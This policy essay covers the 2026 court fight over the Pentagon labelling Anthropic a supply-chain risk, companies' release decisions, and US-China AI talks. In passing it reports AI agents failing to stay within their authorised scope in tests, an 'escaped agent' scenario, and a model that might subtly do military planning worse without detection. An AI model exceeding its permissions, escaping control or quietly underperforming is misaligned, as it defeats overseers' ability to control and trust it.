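The two courts could reach opposite results because the Pentagon had used two statutes. The statute in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so, and held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements. The appeals court applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and decided that a company can be a risk under that law without a bad motive. Its majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

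Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but other agencies may use it. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government needed only one win to create legal risk for those contractors. Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in late November. Morse (2026) gives the request a fair chance in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three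 major cases since 2018.

### Did Anthropic have a veto?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The evidence in the California case mostly contradicts him. The limits on use were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude, and it could not alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon had it.

The Pentagon's best evidence comes from Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, who described a meeting with Anthropic's leaders in December 2025. He said they told him the military would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of the two limits. A commander could reasonably refuse to fight on those terms. But this was an offer to relax a limit in an emergency, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

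Anthropic can't change the copy of Claude on a military computer, but because it trains the models, it decides what the next version will refuse to do. The appeals court's majority relied on this control when it held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" changes to Claude's design. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

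But this argument applies to any frontier developer. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other company's black box, and every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also test each version of Claude before using it. They would probably notice if a new version refused to plan a supply route, but they might not notice if it planned the route slightly worse.

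The dispute also showed how much the Pentagon wanted Claude. As an alternative to the blacklist, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods it considers essential. Lin said that Anthropic could hardly be both essential to national security and a threat to it. The military used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks had failed, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

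A supplier's refusal works as a veto only if the customer can't go elsewhere, and the Pentagon could. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. According to an expert comment published by the University of Oxford (2026), OpenAI quickly accepted a clause on "any lawful purposes", along with safeguards that reportedly include limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI's models would run only in the cloud, and engineers with security clearance would work inside the Pentagon. If OpenAI directs those engineers and controls that cloud, it may have more practical control than Anthropic did, even though it formally conceded more. Amodei told his staff that the arrangement was "safety theater". Outsiders can't determine how much control OpenAI has, because the contract is secret.

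Anthropic also had alternatives. It listed its shares on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, while the Pentagon's designation was still in force. A company of that size could survive losing a $200 million contract. Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, one of the measures the California court found unlawful, was much more dangerous to it.

### Decisions that companies make alone

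In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI made this decision itself, whereas in June the government had stopped models that their developer wanted to sell.

OpenAI probably made the right choice, given what its agents had done in July. But it also designed the tests, interpreted the results and decided how bad a result had to be to stop the release. No American agency had to approve the release, so OpenAI could have gone ahead despite the same results. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but it would first have to find out about the problem.

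Companies also decide who may buy their models. In April, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview, an earlier model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations that would use it for defence. In September 2025 it had already stopped serving any company more than half owned by entities in China or other countries it considers adversarial, wherever the company was based. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* cites an executive's estimate that this could cost Anthropic revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

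That policy resembles an export control written by a private company. Anthropic had good reasons for it, including the possibility that a government could force such customers to hand over data or help its spies. But a Singaporean company with a Chinese parent had nobody to appeal to, whereas Anthropic could go to court when Hegseth blacklisted it.

### What would follow from Altman's claim

Altman told the Security Council that laboratories alone must not make the most important decisions about AI. Hegseth had made nearly the same point in February, when he wrote that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the fate of the armed forces. Few people disagree with the principle, and OpenAI would give something up for it only if the company let an outsider overrule its decisions.

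OpenAI could share important decisions with governments without waiting for a new law. It could publish, in advance, the test results that would lead it to hold back a model. It could also give its results to a public body before each release and sign a contract not to launch until that body agreed. The American testing centre would need far more staff to do this properly, and OpenAI could lose customers after a delay of even a few weeks if its competitors made no such promise. That risk is a fair argument for a law that covers all developers. But Altman opposed mandatory approval in his 2025 testimony, so he would have to explain which important decisions he wants governments to share.

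Altman's claim can be taken too far, as the Pentagon dispute shows. If elected governments should always prevail, Anthropic should have dropped its limits on surveillance as soon as the administration asked. Altman's word "alone" leaves room for a better arrangement, in which releasing a powerful model requires the consent of both its developer and a public authority, so that either could stop a release it considered dangerous.

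Requiring two consents would sometimes delay useful models. A government could also withhold consent to punish a critic, a realistic worry after the California ruling. The authority would have to publish its reasons, and companies would need a quick way to appeal.

Such a rule also wouldn't settle what a government may do with a model it has bought, because officials would be judging their own conduct. A legislature is better placed to set those limits. Yet OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated their safeguards without congressional oversight, according to the University of Oxford comment. Congress has at least asked for advice, and MeriTalk describes a July report by the Congressional Research Service that sets out options on the government's power to restrict AI providers.

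### Where governments want authority to lie

The United States wants each country to govern AI for itself. Trump told the General Assembly that his government would watch AI "closely through the Department of Justice", according to Arab News. His export order, however, applied to every foreigner. As long as most leading models are American and there is no international body, the US government decides who abroad can use them, and the people affected have no vote in the United States.

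China calls for stronger international frameworks and emergency response. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Xi Jinping said in Washington on 24 September that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. China already requires companies to pass a security assessment and register with the regulator before they offer a chatbot to the public. It could therefore support quite demanding international rules without adding much to its own developers' obligations, provided that foreigners did not carry out the inspections.

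Britain and France want governments to write rules together, and the EU already has binding ones. But nearly all the companies concerned are based elsewhere and can decline to sell in Europe. In 2024 Meta kept an image-processing version of its Llama model out of the EU, complaining that European regulation was unpredictable. If Washington also applied a common standard, companies would no longer be able to avoid the rules by staying out of Europe.

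Developing countries worry about being excluded from both the technology and decisions about it. The June order makes the first worry more concrete. A health ministry that comes to depend on an American model could lose access overnight without being told why. A vote in a UN body would be little help if the United States ignored the result. Open models and domestic computing power would reduce the risk, which helps explain why governments at the Geneva dialogue put capacity-building first.

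The United States and China have also begun to deal with each other directly. On 25 September, the day after the summit, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a series of talks, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. The United States calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China prefers "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

These talks are between governments, and as far as either has disclosed, no company takes part in them. Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg attended the White House dinner after the summit, which gave them access to both presidents but no formal part in the negotiations.

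In practice, the incident channel will still depend on companies. An American official can't warn Beijing about an escaped agent until the developer has noticed the escape and told the government. Even then the warning could be late, as it was in the Medicare case. To make the channel quick, the two governments would need to require their own developers to report incidents, but so far American federal guidance on reporting is only voluntary.

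### Who is missing when executives speak for industry

The lawsuit in Washington gives some idea of who submits written arguments when a body accepts them from outsiders. According to the Clearinghouse, those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic included app developers, civil liberties organisations, retired military officers, 149 former judges, and Catholic theologians. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, also filed one in their personal capacities, and evidently did not think that their chief executives spoke for them on this subject.

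Chinese developers are the most obvious group missing from meetings with American executives. A Chinese diplomat can state Beijing's policy but probably can't explain how DeepSeek tests a model. The developers' absence also tilts the discussion toward remedies that suit closed models, such as withdrawing a model after an incident. Delangue spoke for open models at the Security Council, but his company does not build the strongest ones.

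Smaller firms mostly build products on other companies' models, and both disputes of 2026 created work for them. National Law Review advised businesses to check their internal tools, sales platforms and automatic routing for hidden links to the two banned models. Contractors had to make similar checks after the Pentagon's blacklist. If officials consulted smaller firms, the firms would probably ask for advance notice and time to switch suppliers. A frontier developer has less reason to request either, since easy switching helps its customers leave.

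Workers are missing too. An executive can estimate how quickly AI will take over a task, but he sells the AI and may know little about what happens to the people who used to do the job. Organisers can easily correct this by inviting union leaders, as the Senate did for its first AI forum.

Countries without laboratories may have the most to lose from their absence. The University of Oxford comment notes that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon prohibit mass surveillance of foreigners. Anthropic risked its business with the entire federal government to protect Americans from such surveillance, and the Pentagon was prepared to blacklist the company over this. In the published record of their negotiations, neither side proposed the same protection for foreigners.
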